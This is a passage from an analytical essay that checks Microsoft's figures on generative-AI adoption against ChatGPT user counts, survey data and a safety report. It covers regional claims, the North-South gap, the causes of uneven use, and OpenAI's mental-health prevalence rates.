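| Period | Microsoft's world rate | Implied AI users | ChatGPT's weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 800 million | 700 million (July 2025) |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 864 million | 800 million (October 2025) |
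| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 943 million | 900 million (February 2026) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 996 million | 1 billion (July 2026) |

The two columns match closely, even though one comes from Windows and StatCounter and the other from OpenAI's servers. The match is a little too close, because Microsoft's total should be well above ChatGPT's. Microsoft's covers 19 services and probably a month rather than a week, and it includes China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT.

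At the 15.4% rate in Microsoft's first table, China had about 150 million users in the second half of 2025, which leaves some 710 million for the rest of the world. OpenAI reported 800 million users for ChatGPT alone. Both figures can be right if at least 90 million of ChatGPT's users, or 11%, were duplicates, scripts, or people younger than 15 or older than 64. That is plausible, but it assumes that nobody outside China used only Gemini, Copilot or another rival. If 100 million people did, nearly a quarter of ChatGPT's count would have to be excluded. Microsoft's world total is therefore probably too low, unless OpenAI's count contains a great many duplicates.

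The global figure is unlikely to be as far below the true rate as the American figure seems to be. Doubling the rate for late 2025 would mean about 1.7 billion users. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the Gemini app's 650 million monthly users and China's 150 million add up to 1.6 billion, even if nobody used more than one of them. Some of the remaining people could be using Meta AI, or using ChatGPT every month but not most weeks, but many people use more than one chatbot. The error therefore probably differs from country to country, which makes a map more misleading than a uniform error would.

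Microsoft's January release describes 16.3% as "roughly one in six people worldwide", which makes the total look larger because the rate applies to people of working age. That rate implies 864 million users, which is closer to one in ten of the world's 8.2 billion people. Children and pensioners use AI too, but the share would be one in six only if they used it at the same rate as working-age people.

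The same slip might explain Microsoft's figure of more than 1.2 billion people who have ever used AI, since 15.1% of the entire world population is 1.24 billion. This could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the 1.2 billion is the 800 million in the first row of the table scaled up to people of all ages, rather than a count of people who have ever used AI.

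## Which countries are above half and which are below a tenth

Microsoft publishes an AI adoption rate for each of its 147 economies, so readers can check the report's claim by counting. In the first half of 2025, the period covered by the report's map, two economies were above 50% and 58 were below 10%. The report's description fits the economies above 50% fairly well. For those below 10%, it fits well in Africa, partly in Asia and badly in Latin America.

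### Above half

Only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, the two economies that section 2.3.1 names, were above 50%. "Some countries" therefore means two, with a combined population of about 17 million, or 0.2% of the world's population. Norway came third, 13 points behind Singapore, so any threshold from 46% to 58% would have selected the same two.

The table combines Microsoft's figures for 2025 and early 2026 with figures for the second quarter of 2026 from *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan.

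| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| Qatar | 35.7% | 38.3% | 41.8% | 43.5% |
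| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

No other country had passed 50% by June 2026, though Ireland was only a tenth of a point short. Its adoption rate had risen 3.8 points in the first quarter, and Microsoft's *Ireland remains a top global market for AI adoption* (2026) projected that it would pass 50% in the second quarter if that pace held, but it rose only 1.5 points.

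Ireland, France and Norway each need a smaller gain to pass 50% than they made in the second quarter, so the third-quarter figures will probably show five countries above 50%. The total population of countries above 50% would then rise from 17 million to about 95 million, mostly because of France, which has about 67 million people.

These rates cover people aged 15 to 64, but the wording on the Key developments page is "the population". About 80% of people in the Emirates and 75% in Singapore are in that age range. If nobody else used AI, the rates for the first half of 2025 would have been about 48% and 44% of the whole population, both below half. To reach 50%, about 12% of younger and older people in the Emirates and about 24% in Singapore would have had to use AI. That seems plausible for the Emirates but less certain for Singapore, although plenty of 13-year-olds use chatbots. By mid-2026,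 the Emirates would have been above half even if only people aged 15 to 64 used AI.

The survey estimate by Bick's team, which is nearly twice Microsoft's, makes the United States a third country above half before the report came out. Microsoft ranked 22 economies above the United States in the first half of 2025. Raising their figures by the same ratio would put all 22 above half, but it would also put the Emirates at 113%, so Microsoft can't have undercounted use that badly in all of them. Even if the true rates were only a quarter higher than Microsoft's, Norway, Ireland and France would already have been above half in early 2025, with Spain just short. The report's claim about countries above half is therefore fairly safe, and if it is wrong, it probably understates how many there are.

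### Below a tenth, region by region

The next table shows how many economies in each region are under 10% and what share of the region's people live in them. The shares use United Nations population estimates for 2025, cover people of all ages, and leave out the few countries that aren't in Microsoft's data. Asia here includes the Middle East, Turkey and the Caucasus but not Russia.

| Region | Economies under 10%, first half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Share of people, first half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
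|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 33 of 46 | 33 | 17 | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Asia | 15 of 40 | 12 | 11 | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6 of 24 | 6 | 2 | 8% | 8% | 3% |

Nearly three quarters of African economies had adoption rates under 10% in 2025, a larger share than "much of" Africa suggests. They included Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the continent's most populous countries apart from Egypt. The 13 exceptions were mostly in the north and south. South Africa had the highest rate, 19.3%, and Egypt was at 12.5%.

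Whether adoption was below 10% in "much of Asia" depends on whether one counts countries or people. Fifteen of 40 economies were under 10%, or 12 of 25 without the Middle East, Turkey and the Caucasus. But India was at 14.2% and China at 15.4%, and they have about 60% of Asia's people. Only 18% of Asians lived in an economy under 10%, most of them in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Iran and Thailand. North Korea and Yemen aren't in the data but surely belong below 10%, and adding them would raise the share to about 19%. If India and China are left out, the share was 45%, and "much of Asia" is a reasonable description.

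The report's figures are for the first half of 2025. Microsoft released its next set in January 2026, after the report's evidence cut-off and a few weeks before its publication. In the new figures, Pakistan, Iran and Thailand had all crossed 10%, though none by more than a percentage point, and the share of Asians living in countries below 10% had halved.

The phrase "much of" is inaccurate for Latin America, whether by number of economies or by population. The six economies under 10% were Venezuela, Haiti, Cuba, Guyana, Suriname and French Guiana, with a combined population of about 53 million. Brazil, at 15.6%, and Mexico, at 16.7%, have just over half of the region's population. Colombia was at 20.4%, and Costa Rica, at 25.1%, was within about a percentage point of the United States.

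The report had more reason to name Eastern Europe in its sentence than Latin America. Russia and Belarus were both at 7.6% and Ukraine was at 9.1%. About 190 million people live in those three countries, more than three times as many as in the six Latin American and Caribbean economies. The claim about Asia might look right on a map partly because Russia's colour covers all of Siberia. However, Russia's rate is one of Microsoft's less certain estimates.

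A more generous reading treats Africa, Asia and Latin America as one area, where 54 of 110 economies, almost half, had adoption rates under 10% in early 2025. Those economies had about 2 billion people, or 30% of the total. By the first quarter of 2026, only 30 economies, with about 1 billion people, were still under 10%. The wording in section 2.3.1, that rates were below 10% in "many lower-income economies", avoids the problem with regions because it doesn't mention any.

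The choice between working-age people and the whole population matters more at this end than at the top. If nobody under 15 or over 64 used AI, India's 14.2% would have been about 9.7% of its whole population, and Indonesia's 11.7% would have been about 8%. Moving both countries below a tenth would raise the share of Asians living in such countries from 18% to 54%, and "much of Asia" would be accurate. The assumption is extreme, though, and India would be back at a tenth if just 1% of people in those age groups used AI. By the second half of 2025, India's working-age users alone made up more than a tenth of its whole population.

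### An average of 14.1% with many countries below 10%

Microsoft put average AI adoption in the Global South at 14.1% for the second half of 2025. This average is weighted by population, so it can be above 10% even though many countries are below that level.

Suppose a region consists of one large country and ten smaller ones:

| | Working-age people | Adoption rate | AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
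| One large country | 1,000 million | 16.5% | 165 million |
| Ten smaller countries, 40 million people each | 400 million | 8% | 32 million |
| Whole region | 1,400 million | 14.1% | 197 million |

AI use is below 10% in ten of the eleven countries (91%), but the rate for the region as a whole is well above 10% because 71% of its people live in the one country where use is above 16%. If each country counted equally, the average would be only 8.8%.

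In the real Global South there are two large countries. Microsoft doesn't list the members of each group in its reports, but its averages show which group China is in. A world average of 16.3%, with 24.7% in the North and 14.1% in the South, means that the North has about

(16.3 − 14.1) ÷ (24.7 − 14.1) = 21%

of the world's working-age people. That is about 1.1 billion, and China alone has nearly a billion, so it must be in the South. India and China were at 15.7% and 16.3% in that period. Without them, the average for the rest of the South works out at about 12%.

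### Countries that share a number

The African count depends on fewer measurements than the table suggests. Of the 33 African economies under 10%, 29 have only the average that Microsoft gives a group of neighbours. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), a page that republishes Microsoft's figures, points out that such countries appear with identical values. In early 2025 there were four such groups in Africa:

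| Group | Economies | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and others in West Africa | 12 | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| Ethiopia, Tanzania, Sudan and others in East Africa | 8 | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, Cameroon and others in Central Africa | 5 | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Angola, Mozambique, Malawi and Madagascar | 4 | 8.9% | 10.9% |

These 29 economies have about 1.08 billion people, or 92% of the Africans who lived in an economy under 10%. Of the African economies under 10%, only Kenya, Rwanda, Zimbabwe and Lesotho had their own estimates. The statement about Africa, the only region where "much of" clearly holds, is therefore based on four group averages and four national figures.

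The shared numbers also exaggerate how much changed in early 2026. The number of economies under 10% worldwide fell from 55 to 34 in a single quarter, but 20 of the 21 that crossed were in three groups whose averages rose by 0.8 to 1.3 points. The West African group, whose 12 countries include Nigeria with about 240 million people, went from 9.3% to 10.1%. The southern African group went from 9.7% to 10.9%, and a South American group that includes Venezuela went from 9.0% to 10.3%. The other economy was Myanmar, which reached exactly 10.0%.

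Fewer countries probably crossed 10% in the second quarter. The Global South's average rose from 15.4% to 16.2%, according to Al Bayan. If the lowest rates rose in proportion, Lesotho crossed 10%, while Kenya reached about 9.2% and the East African group about 8%. Africa would then have had 16 economies under 10%, one fewer than in the first quarter. Individual countries can rise much faster, as Thailand did from 9.1% in early 2025 to 13.4% by the second quarter of 2026, according to InfoQuest.

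### How much error the claim can take

No country was near the 50% line in early 2025, but a quarter of all the economies were within two percentage points of the 10% line. Moving that lower line to 8% would have cut the number of economies below it from 58 to 32, and moving it to 12% would have raised the number to 68. The 10% figure has no special meaning. Microsoft's January map uses it as the top of the lowest colour band, and the report may have taken it from an earlier map of the same kind or simply used a round number.

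Many economies are close to the line, so modest errors in the estimates change the count a lot. The next table applies the same error to every rate from the first half of 2025.

| If the true rates were | Africa, under 10% | Asia, under 10% | Latin America and Caribbean, under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower than Microsoft's | 41 of 46 | 18 of 40 | 10 of 24 |
| The same as Microsoft's | 33 | 15 | 6 |
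| 25% higher | 16 | 11 | 2 |
| 50% higher | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% higher, as in the US survey | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the estimates were too low by as much as the American one, no African economy would be under 10%, and the only economies in the three regions still below that level would be Cambodia, Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. An error of 25% would leave about 41% of Africans in economies under 10%, down from 76%.

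There is no good reason to assume that Microsoft's estimates have the same error in Ethiopia as in the United States. In the poorest countries, they miss AI use inside messaging apps, which makes them too low, but they also assume a minimum level of computer access, which may make them too high. Applying the East African average to Uganda already implies that an implausibly high share of its internet users use AI. Raising that average by half would imply that practically all of them do.

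"Likely" is therefore reasonable for East Africa, where the true rate would have to be 56% higher than the estimate to reach a tenth. It is too strong for West Africa, where the true rate would have to be only 15% higher. For Nigeria, "around 10%" would have been more accurate.

### What online surveys find

An online survey of dozens of countries, published in 2025 by researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found higher AI use in emerging economies than in rich ones. Microsoft's figures show the opposite. Both results could be accurate, because the survey covers only people who answer online surveys, and in poorer countries they differ much more from the rest of the population.

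The first group missing is people who are offline. According to Microsoft, 65.7% of people in the Global South have internet access, compared with 90.1% in the North. If only people online use AI, its rates for early 2026 convert as follows:

| | Share of working-age people who use AI | Share online | Implied share of people online who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 27.5% | 90.1% | 31% |
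| Global South | 15.4% | 65.7% | 23% |

So a perfect random sample of internet users would find a smaller gap between North and South than Microsoft does, but it wouldn't reverse the order. (The conversion is rough, since the internet figures aren't limited to people of working age.)

A reversal happens only if the sample also overrepresents people who are unusually likely to use AI. In many poorer countries, online survey panel members are more likely than other people to be young, educated and urban.

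| | Poorer country | Richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 100, of whom 60 use AI | 400, of whom 200 use AI |
| Other people online | 400, of whom 60 use AI | 500, of whom 100 use AI |
| People offline | 500, none of whom use AI | 100, none of whom use AI |
| Share of all adults who use AI | 12% | 30% |
| Share in an online survey | 51% | 33% |

In the richer country the survey's respondents resemble everyone online, so the result of 33% is close to the true 30%. In the poorer country eight in ten respondents are graduates, and the survey gives

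0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15% = 51%

although the true share is 12%. Everyone answered truthfully. The survey company could weight the answers so that graduates count for no more than their real share of people online, which would bring the result down to 24%. It still couldn't weight for people who are offline, because none of them answered.

In the example, graduates in the poorer country use AI more than graduates in the richer one (60% against 50%), which Microsoft's averages don't show. If real emerging economies are like this, the Melbourne and KPMG finding is useful to a company or university that wants to understand the people it deals with there. But it can't be used to test a claim about the share of a country's population that uses AI.

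### What a national survey would have to show

Household surveys, in which interviewers visit a random sample of homes, can include people who are offline, so they are the best way to test Microsoft's rates in poorer countries. But their results often cover only internet users, and must be adjusted to count people who are offline before they can be compared with Microsoft's. If 30% of internet users in a country use AI and 60% of people are online, the comparable figure is 18%.

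The table gives Microsoft's rates for five large countries in the first quarter of 2026. It also gives the rates a survey would find if Microsoft undercounted in those countries as much as it seems to in the United States, where the survey figure for that quarter was about 1.85 times Microsoft's.

| Country | Microsoft's estimate | Survey result if the American gap applied |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 23.1% | 43% |
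| Brazil | 19.1% | 35% |
| India | 17.6% | 33% |
| Nigeria | 10.1% | 19% |
| Kenya | 8.7% | 16% |

A result near the middle column would suggest that the method works better in these countries than in the United States. A result near the last column for Kenya, for example, would mean that the country doesn't belong below 10%, though it is one of the few African countries with its own estimate in that range. Nigeria's figure is the West African average, because Microsoft didn't produce a separate estimate for the country. A Nigerian survey that found 19% would therefore show that the average is a poor guide to Nigeria, but not that Microsoft had mismeasured it.

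Even a survey of 1,000 people could distinguish between these possibilities. If it found a rate of 8.7%, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points either way, so the true rate would probably be between 7% and 10.4%, which rules out 16%. But determining whether the country is below a tenth would take several thousand interviews, and more if the interviewers visited neighbouring homes whose residents gave similar answers. For a country close to 10%, an ordinary national survey therefore couldn't confirm the report's claim any better than Microsoft's estimate does.

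The report uses "likely" and the press release uses "estimated" only for the low end, but both ends come from the same Microsoft table, so "estimated" applies equally to the figure for the United Arab Emirates. "Likely" is appropriate at the low end because the count there depends on group averages and small margins, but a reader would naturally take it as doubt about the 10%. The list of regions is a bigger problem, because Microsoft's figures show that more than nine in ten people in Latin America and the Caribbean lived in a country where adoption was above 10%.

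## Why use differs between countries and whether the gap is widening

A country can have a low AI adoption rate because many of its internet users don't use AI, or because few of its people are online, even if most of those who are online use AI.

### Offline, or online without AI

If only people online use AI, Microsoft's figures for early 2026 imply that 30.5% of internet users in the Global North use it, compared with 23.4% in the Global South. Internet access also differs, with 90.1% of people online in the North and 65.7% in the South. Together, these differences account for the 12.1-point gap in adoption. If the South had the North's internet access but its internet users still took up AI at their present rate, its adoption would be 90.1% × 23.4% = 21.1%, which would close 5.7 points of the gap. If internet access stayed the same but the South's internet users took up AI at the North's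 rate, adoption would be 65.7% × 30.5% = 20.0%, which would close 4.6 points. Closing the remaining 1.8 points would require both changes.

So being offline and not using AI while online contribute about equally to the gap. The calculation probably slightly overstates the effect of internet access, because people who are still offline tend to be older, poorer and less educated than those online, and would be slower to take up AI once connected.

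The internet figures, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), are also for 2024. They imply that about 29% of the world is offline. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, gives a figure of 25%. If the whole difference is due to people in the South coming online since 2024, about 71% of the South is now connected, and only about 22% of its internet users use AI. People who are online but don't use AI would then explain more of the gap.

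### Income, electricity, devices and skills

Nearly all the countries at the bottom of Microsoft's table are poor, and in late 2025 the ten countries with the largest gains in percentage points were all high-income economies. But income predicts use poorly in the middle of the table. In Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, Japan, Greece and Kuwait were all at 19.1%, behind Vietnam (23.5%), Costa Rica (26.5%) and Jordan (27.0%).

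Microsoft's method includes an estimate of computer access, so countries where few people can afford a computer get a lower rate partly because of how the rate is calculated. The lower rate may well be accurate, but it means nobody can use these rates to show how much the price of a laptop limits AI use. Basic chatbots are free, so any effect of cost must come mostly from the price of devices and data plans. Measuring that effect would take surveys that ask people what they own and what they pay.

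Electricity explains less than one might think. In the South 88.9% of people have access to it, so 11.1% don't, while 34.3% are offline. At most a third of the people who are offline are therefore without power. (Access isn't the same as a supply that works every evening, and Microsoft blames a lack of "reliable" electricity, which its figures don't measure.)

Microsoft also lists digital skills, at 70.1% in the North and 48.2% in the South. These numbers are treacherous. Microsoft presents them as shares of the whole population, but the ITU measure it cites covers "internet users with basic information and data literacy skills", which could mean a share of internet users only. The choice reverses the conclusion:

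| If the skills figure is a share of | Skilled people in the North | Who use AI | Skilled people in the South | Who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 70.1% | 39% | 48.2% | 32% |
| Internet users | 63.2% | 44% | 31.7% | 49% |

The table is based on the assumption that only people with these skills use AI, which can't be quite true. On the first reading, skilled people in the South still use AI less than skilled people in the North, so something besides skills must be limiting their use. On the second reading, they use it more, and the shortage of skills would be enough to explain the whole gap. More direct evidence comes from teachers. The United Nations panel reports that those who don't use AI tools most often give a lack of knowledge and skills as the reason.

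### Language

Chatbots are less useful to people whose languages they handle badly. Bengio and colleagues cite weaker results across 83 languages, and a test in which AI correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. More than 7,000 languages are spoken worldwide, and the United Nations panel says AI development and testing reflect only a small fraction of them. The panel also cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages have enough speakers online, and enough data, for AI to serve them properly.

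The country rates are mixed evidence on whether how well AI works in a language determines how many people use it. Norway, which has about five and a half million people and its own language, was at 48.6% in early 2026, compared with 31.3% for the United States, although English-speaking countries should lead if language mattered most. But Norwegians can fall back on English, which most Ethiopians can't.

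A better test is to watch what happens when a model improves in one language. Microsoft does this for Japan. On a broad exam-style test, an early ChatGPT model scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. By August 2025, on a harder version, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese. Japan's adoption rate rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, almost twice as fast as the world's. (Microsoft says that Japan's latest rise was "more than three times faster" than the world average. Its own figures, 3.4 points against 1.5, make it a little over twice.)

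So models' better Japanese probably helped, but Japan's rate was still only about 22%, well below that of the United States, after the language gap on these tests had disappeared. Kenya also doesn't fit the theory well. Swahili is one of the 14 languages in the tests Microsoft uses to show that models have improved outside English, but Kenya's rate rose by only 12% over a period when the world's rose by 18%. Kenyans who are online may mostly use English with chatbots. Exam questions translated from English also test little local knowledge, such as what people in Mombasa eat for breakfast, so a model can do well on them and still fail the kind of test on which the score for Ethiopia was 12%.

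### South Korea

South Korea is the best case for studying causes, because its income, electricity and internet access barely changed while its AI use rose sharply. In early 2025 its rate of use was 25.9%, just behind the United States. It climbed from 25th to 18th place in the second half of that year and to 12th by June 2026, when its rate of 40.6% was more than seven percentage points above the American rate. Microsoft found that South Korea had the largest rise of any major economy for three quarters running, according to the Korean news report *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승* (조, 2026).

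In January 2026, Microsoft attributed the rise in South Korea's AI use to government policy, AI models' improved Korean, and an April 2025 craze for turning photographs into images in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli.

The policies came too late to have much effect on chatbot use by December 2025. South Korea set up its National AI Strategy Committee only that September, and the additional AI-focused science high schools it announced late in the year were still at the planning stage. Policy could matter more for the 2026 figures.

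The craze came before the half-year in which Microsoft measured the surge, but it could still explain the surge, because the half-yearly rates are probably averages of monthly ones. Suppose use was 21% from January to March, jumped to 30% in April and stayed there. The average would be 25.5% for the first half of the year and 30% for the second, a rise of 4.5 points even though use didn't change during the second half. The actual rise was 4.8 points, so a single event in April could account for nearly all of it, provided the people who tried AI for the pictures kept using it.

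The evidence for language is better. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Americans got the same models but had less to gain, because the older ones already handled English well. From October 2024 to the end of 2025, the number of AI users grew by 81% in South Korea and 25% in the United States, roughly as expected if language was the obstacle. By May 2026, Microsoft gave only one of its three original reasons for the surge, GPT-5's better Korean.

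Better performance in Korean may not fully explain South Korea's rise in adoption. The largest increase, 6.4 points, came in the first quarter of 2026, about half a year after GPT-5 had already scored full marks in Korean. People may need time to notice that a product has improved, or they may copy their colleagues. South Korea's rise shows that a rich, well-connected country can increase its adoption rate by more than half in a year, but it is much weaker evidence about countries where a third of the people are offline.

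### Government policy in the Emirates

Microsoft attributes the United Arab Emirates' top position to early planning. The country appointed a minister for AI and launched a national strategy in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. About 67% of its people say they trust AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

Trust and use go together, but people may trust a tool because they use it. The Emirates' 2017 strategy also can't explain why their lead over Singapore grew from less than one point in early 2025 to nine points by the second quarter of 2026, since it was in force the whole time. If government action caused the lead to grow, it must have been something more recent.

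Comparing all countries that have a national AI strategy with all those that don't also wouldn't show whether strategies increase AI use. Fewer than a third of developing countries have one, according to the United Nations panel, so it would mostly compare richer countries with poorer ones.

### Blocked services and DeepSeek

Some people are online, have the skills and speak a language that AI handles well, but can't easily get the leading chatbots. Microsoft names China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus as places where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot in these countries. Its market share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia.

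Only 8.4% of working-age people in Belarus, 8.0% in Russia and 6.1% in Cuba used AI in late 2025, so even a large share of these markets is small. Restrictions aren't the obvious reason for every low rate in the region, since Ukraine, which isn't on Microsoft's list, was at 9.0%.

Growth in use is better evidence of what had been holding people back. China's rate more than doubled after DeepSeek launched its new model in January 2025. Between the first half of that year and the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's estimates of use rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide. This is what one would expect if the obstacle had been a lack of available services, although Microsoft has poor data on Russia and Iran.

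Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. It attributes this to the service being free, with no need for a credit card, and to Chinese companies such as Huawei promoting it through partnerships with telecoms firms. Price alone can't explain the difference, because ChatGPT also has a free version, but ChatGPT may not have had comparable promotion and bundling.

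Market share describes which service people choose once they use AI. If 100 people in a town use AI and 15 of them use DeepSeek, but 12 of those would otherwise have used ChatGPT, DeepSeek has added three AI users. To see whether it brought new people in, one has to look at total use. The four group averages that cover most of sub-Saharan Africa rose by 16% to 24% from early 2025 to early 2026, while the whole Global South rose by 18%. The African increase was therefore normal or slightly better, and much smaller than China's. DeepSeek's popularity in Africa is good evidence that people there will take a free service that somebody brings to them, but weak evidence that price was what kept non-users away.

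### Three ways to measure the gap

In 2025 Microsoft described AI use in the North as "roughly double" that in the South. The table lists every comparable figure since then, including InfoQuest's for the second quarter of 2026.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
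| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between the North and the South has widened in percentage points every time it has been measured, but the ratio between them has hardly changed. Microsoft's statement that adoption in the North grew "more than twice as fast" in early 2026 compares a rise of 2.8 percentage points with one of 1.3. Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, at 5.2% against 4.7%, though rounding alone could explain the difference.

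(The jump of 1.5 points in early 2026 also looks bigger than it was. Microsoft switched from half-years to quarters, so the middle of one period is four and a half months from the middle of the next, then three months from the one after. Per month, the gap grew by about 0.13 points during 2025, 0.33 points into early 2026 and 0.17 points after that.)

A third way to measure the gap is by how many years the South is behind the North. If the South keeps adding 0.8 points a quarter, it will reach the North's early-2025 rate in mid-2028, a little over three years later. It's impossible to tell whether that delay is getting longer, because there are no figures for either group before 2025.

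The South has nearly four times as many people of working age as the North. Between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, it added about 130 million AI users, while the North added about 65 million. Roughly two thirds of the world's AI users now live in the South, many of them in China and India. The best measure of the gap depends on the question. The gap in percentage points shows how many people in every hundred are missing out, and the ratio shows whether the South is growing at the same pace as the North.

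South Korea's surge also widened the gap slightly, because Microsoft counts the country in the North, where it has about 3% of the working-age population. Without the surge, the gap would have grown by roughly 2.5 points over the whole period instead of 2.8.

### Why an early gap can close, and why it may not

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again once most people who want them have them. Two hypothetical countries could follow the same curve and level off at 80%, with one four years behind the other.

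| Year | Early country | Late country | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 4% | 18 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 40% | 10% | 30 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 58% | 21% | 37 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 70% | 40% | 30 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 76% | 58% | 18 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 79% | 76% | 3 | 1.04 |

The gap in percentage points grows for the first eight years, so headlines about a widening divide would be correct during that time. But the late country stays four years behind throughout, and the gap closes on its own when the early country runs out of new users.

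In the table the ratio falls from the start, but the real ratio hasn't fallen. A more exact check uses the number of AI users per non-user. If the South were following the same standard S-shaped curve towards 100% as the North, only later, the North's number divided by the South's would stay constant. In the first half of 2025 the North had 22.9 ÷ 77.1 = 0.297 users per non-user and the South had 13.1 ÷ 86.9 = 0.151, so the North's number was 1.97 times as high. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 2.09 times as high. Had the South merely been late, its share of users would have reached about 17.0% by then, but it reached only 16.2%.

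That shortfall is less than a percentage point, and the estimates could easily be off by more. Still, it weakly suggests that AI is spreading a bit more slowly in the South, as well as later. The North has not clearly begun to level off. Norway and Singapore each gained less than a point in the second quarter, but the Emirates, where use is at 73%, gained more than three, so levelling off at around half the population is not inevitable.

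Older technologies give some idea of how long the closing can take. In Microsoft's figures:

| | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 9.2 | 1.10 |
| Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 24.4 | 1.37 |
| AI, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

The ratio is smaller for older technologies, as the curve predicts. But about thirty years after the internet opened to commercial traffic, its gap in percentage points is still twice as large as AI's. If AI follows the internet, its gap in points will grow considerably before it shrinks. Almost nobody can use a chatbot without going online, so AI use in the South can't exceed the share of people there who have internet access.

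### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and its chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the panel's document and that report is not quite independent confirmation.

The United Nations panel says that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that adoption in the global South lags "far behind" the North. In its summary, the panel gives no adoption rate for either group and doesn't say whether the gap is growing. According to a footnote, "over a billion" is a safe inference from separate company totals, since no company publishes a combined figure.

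The panel is more useful on causes. It separates access (people or firms could use AI) from adoption (they have worked it into what they do), and argues that spending on access alone won't bring equal benefits. Community health workers in Rwanda, for example, needed translation as much as an internet connection, and they responded well when a health service tried an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, the national language.

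According to the report, research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and economic studies over-represent large firms and formal jobs. The reasons for low use are therefore least documented in the countries where most people don't use AI. The best-documented explanations come from South Korea and Japan, where use is no longer especially low.

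## How the report connects adoption to risk

A report on AI risk has a simple reason to count users. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 affects 70,000 people if there are 700 million users. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", and they define the last group as risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. For that group, wide use is part of the definition. (The EU's AI Act uses the same term for something else, the risk of "large-scale harm" from general-purpose models.)

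The report's executive summary also warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode people's trust in AI and so slow its adoption.

### The 490,000 estimate

The report's clearest use of a user count is its estimate of how many people in a mental health crisis talk to ChatGPT. The rate comes from a company blog post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October of that year. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues applied that to ChatGPT's user count for July 2025:

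700 million × 0.07% = 490,000 people

OpenAI also published rates for two other kinds of distress. The table applies all three rates to the July count, to the 800 million weekly users of October 2025, and to the 1.2 billion that DoNews reported in December 2026.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | At 700 million | At 800 million | At 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 560,000 | 840,000 |
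| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.05 million | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows can't be added together, because some users show more than one kind of sign. Section 2.3.2 of the safety report gives the first two rates but not the third, for suicidal planning, which is surely at least as serious as attachment to a chatbot.

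The middle column best matches the rates because OpenAI published them in October. The Decoder, a technology news site, used the 800 million figure at the time and got 560,000. Bengio and colleagues combined an October rate with a July count, which made their estimate about 70,000 lower. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate.

### How good the rate is

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% has only one significant digit, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.065% to 0.075%. With rounding alone, the 490,000 could be anywhere from 455,000 to 525,000.

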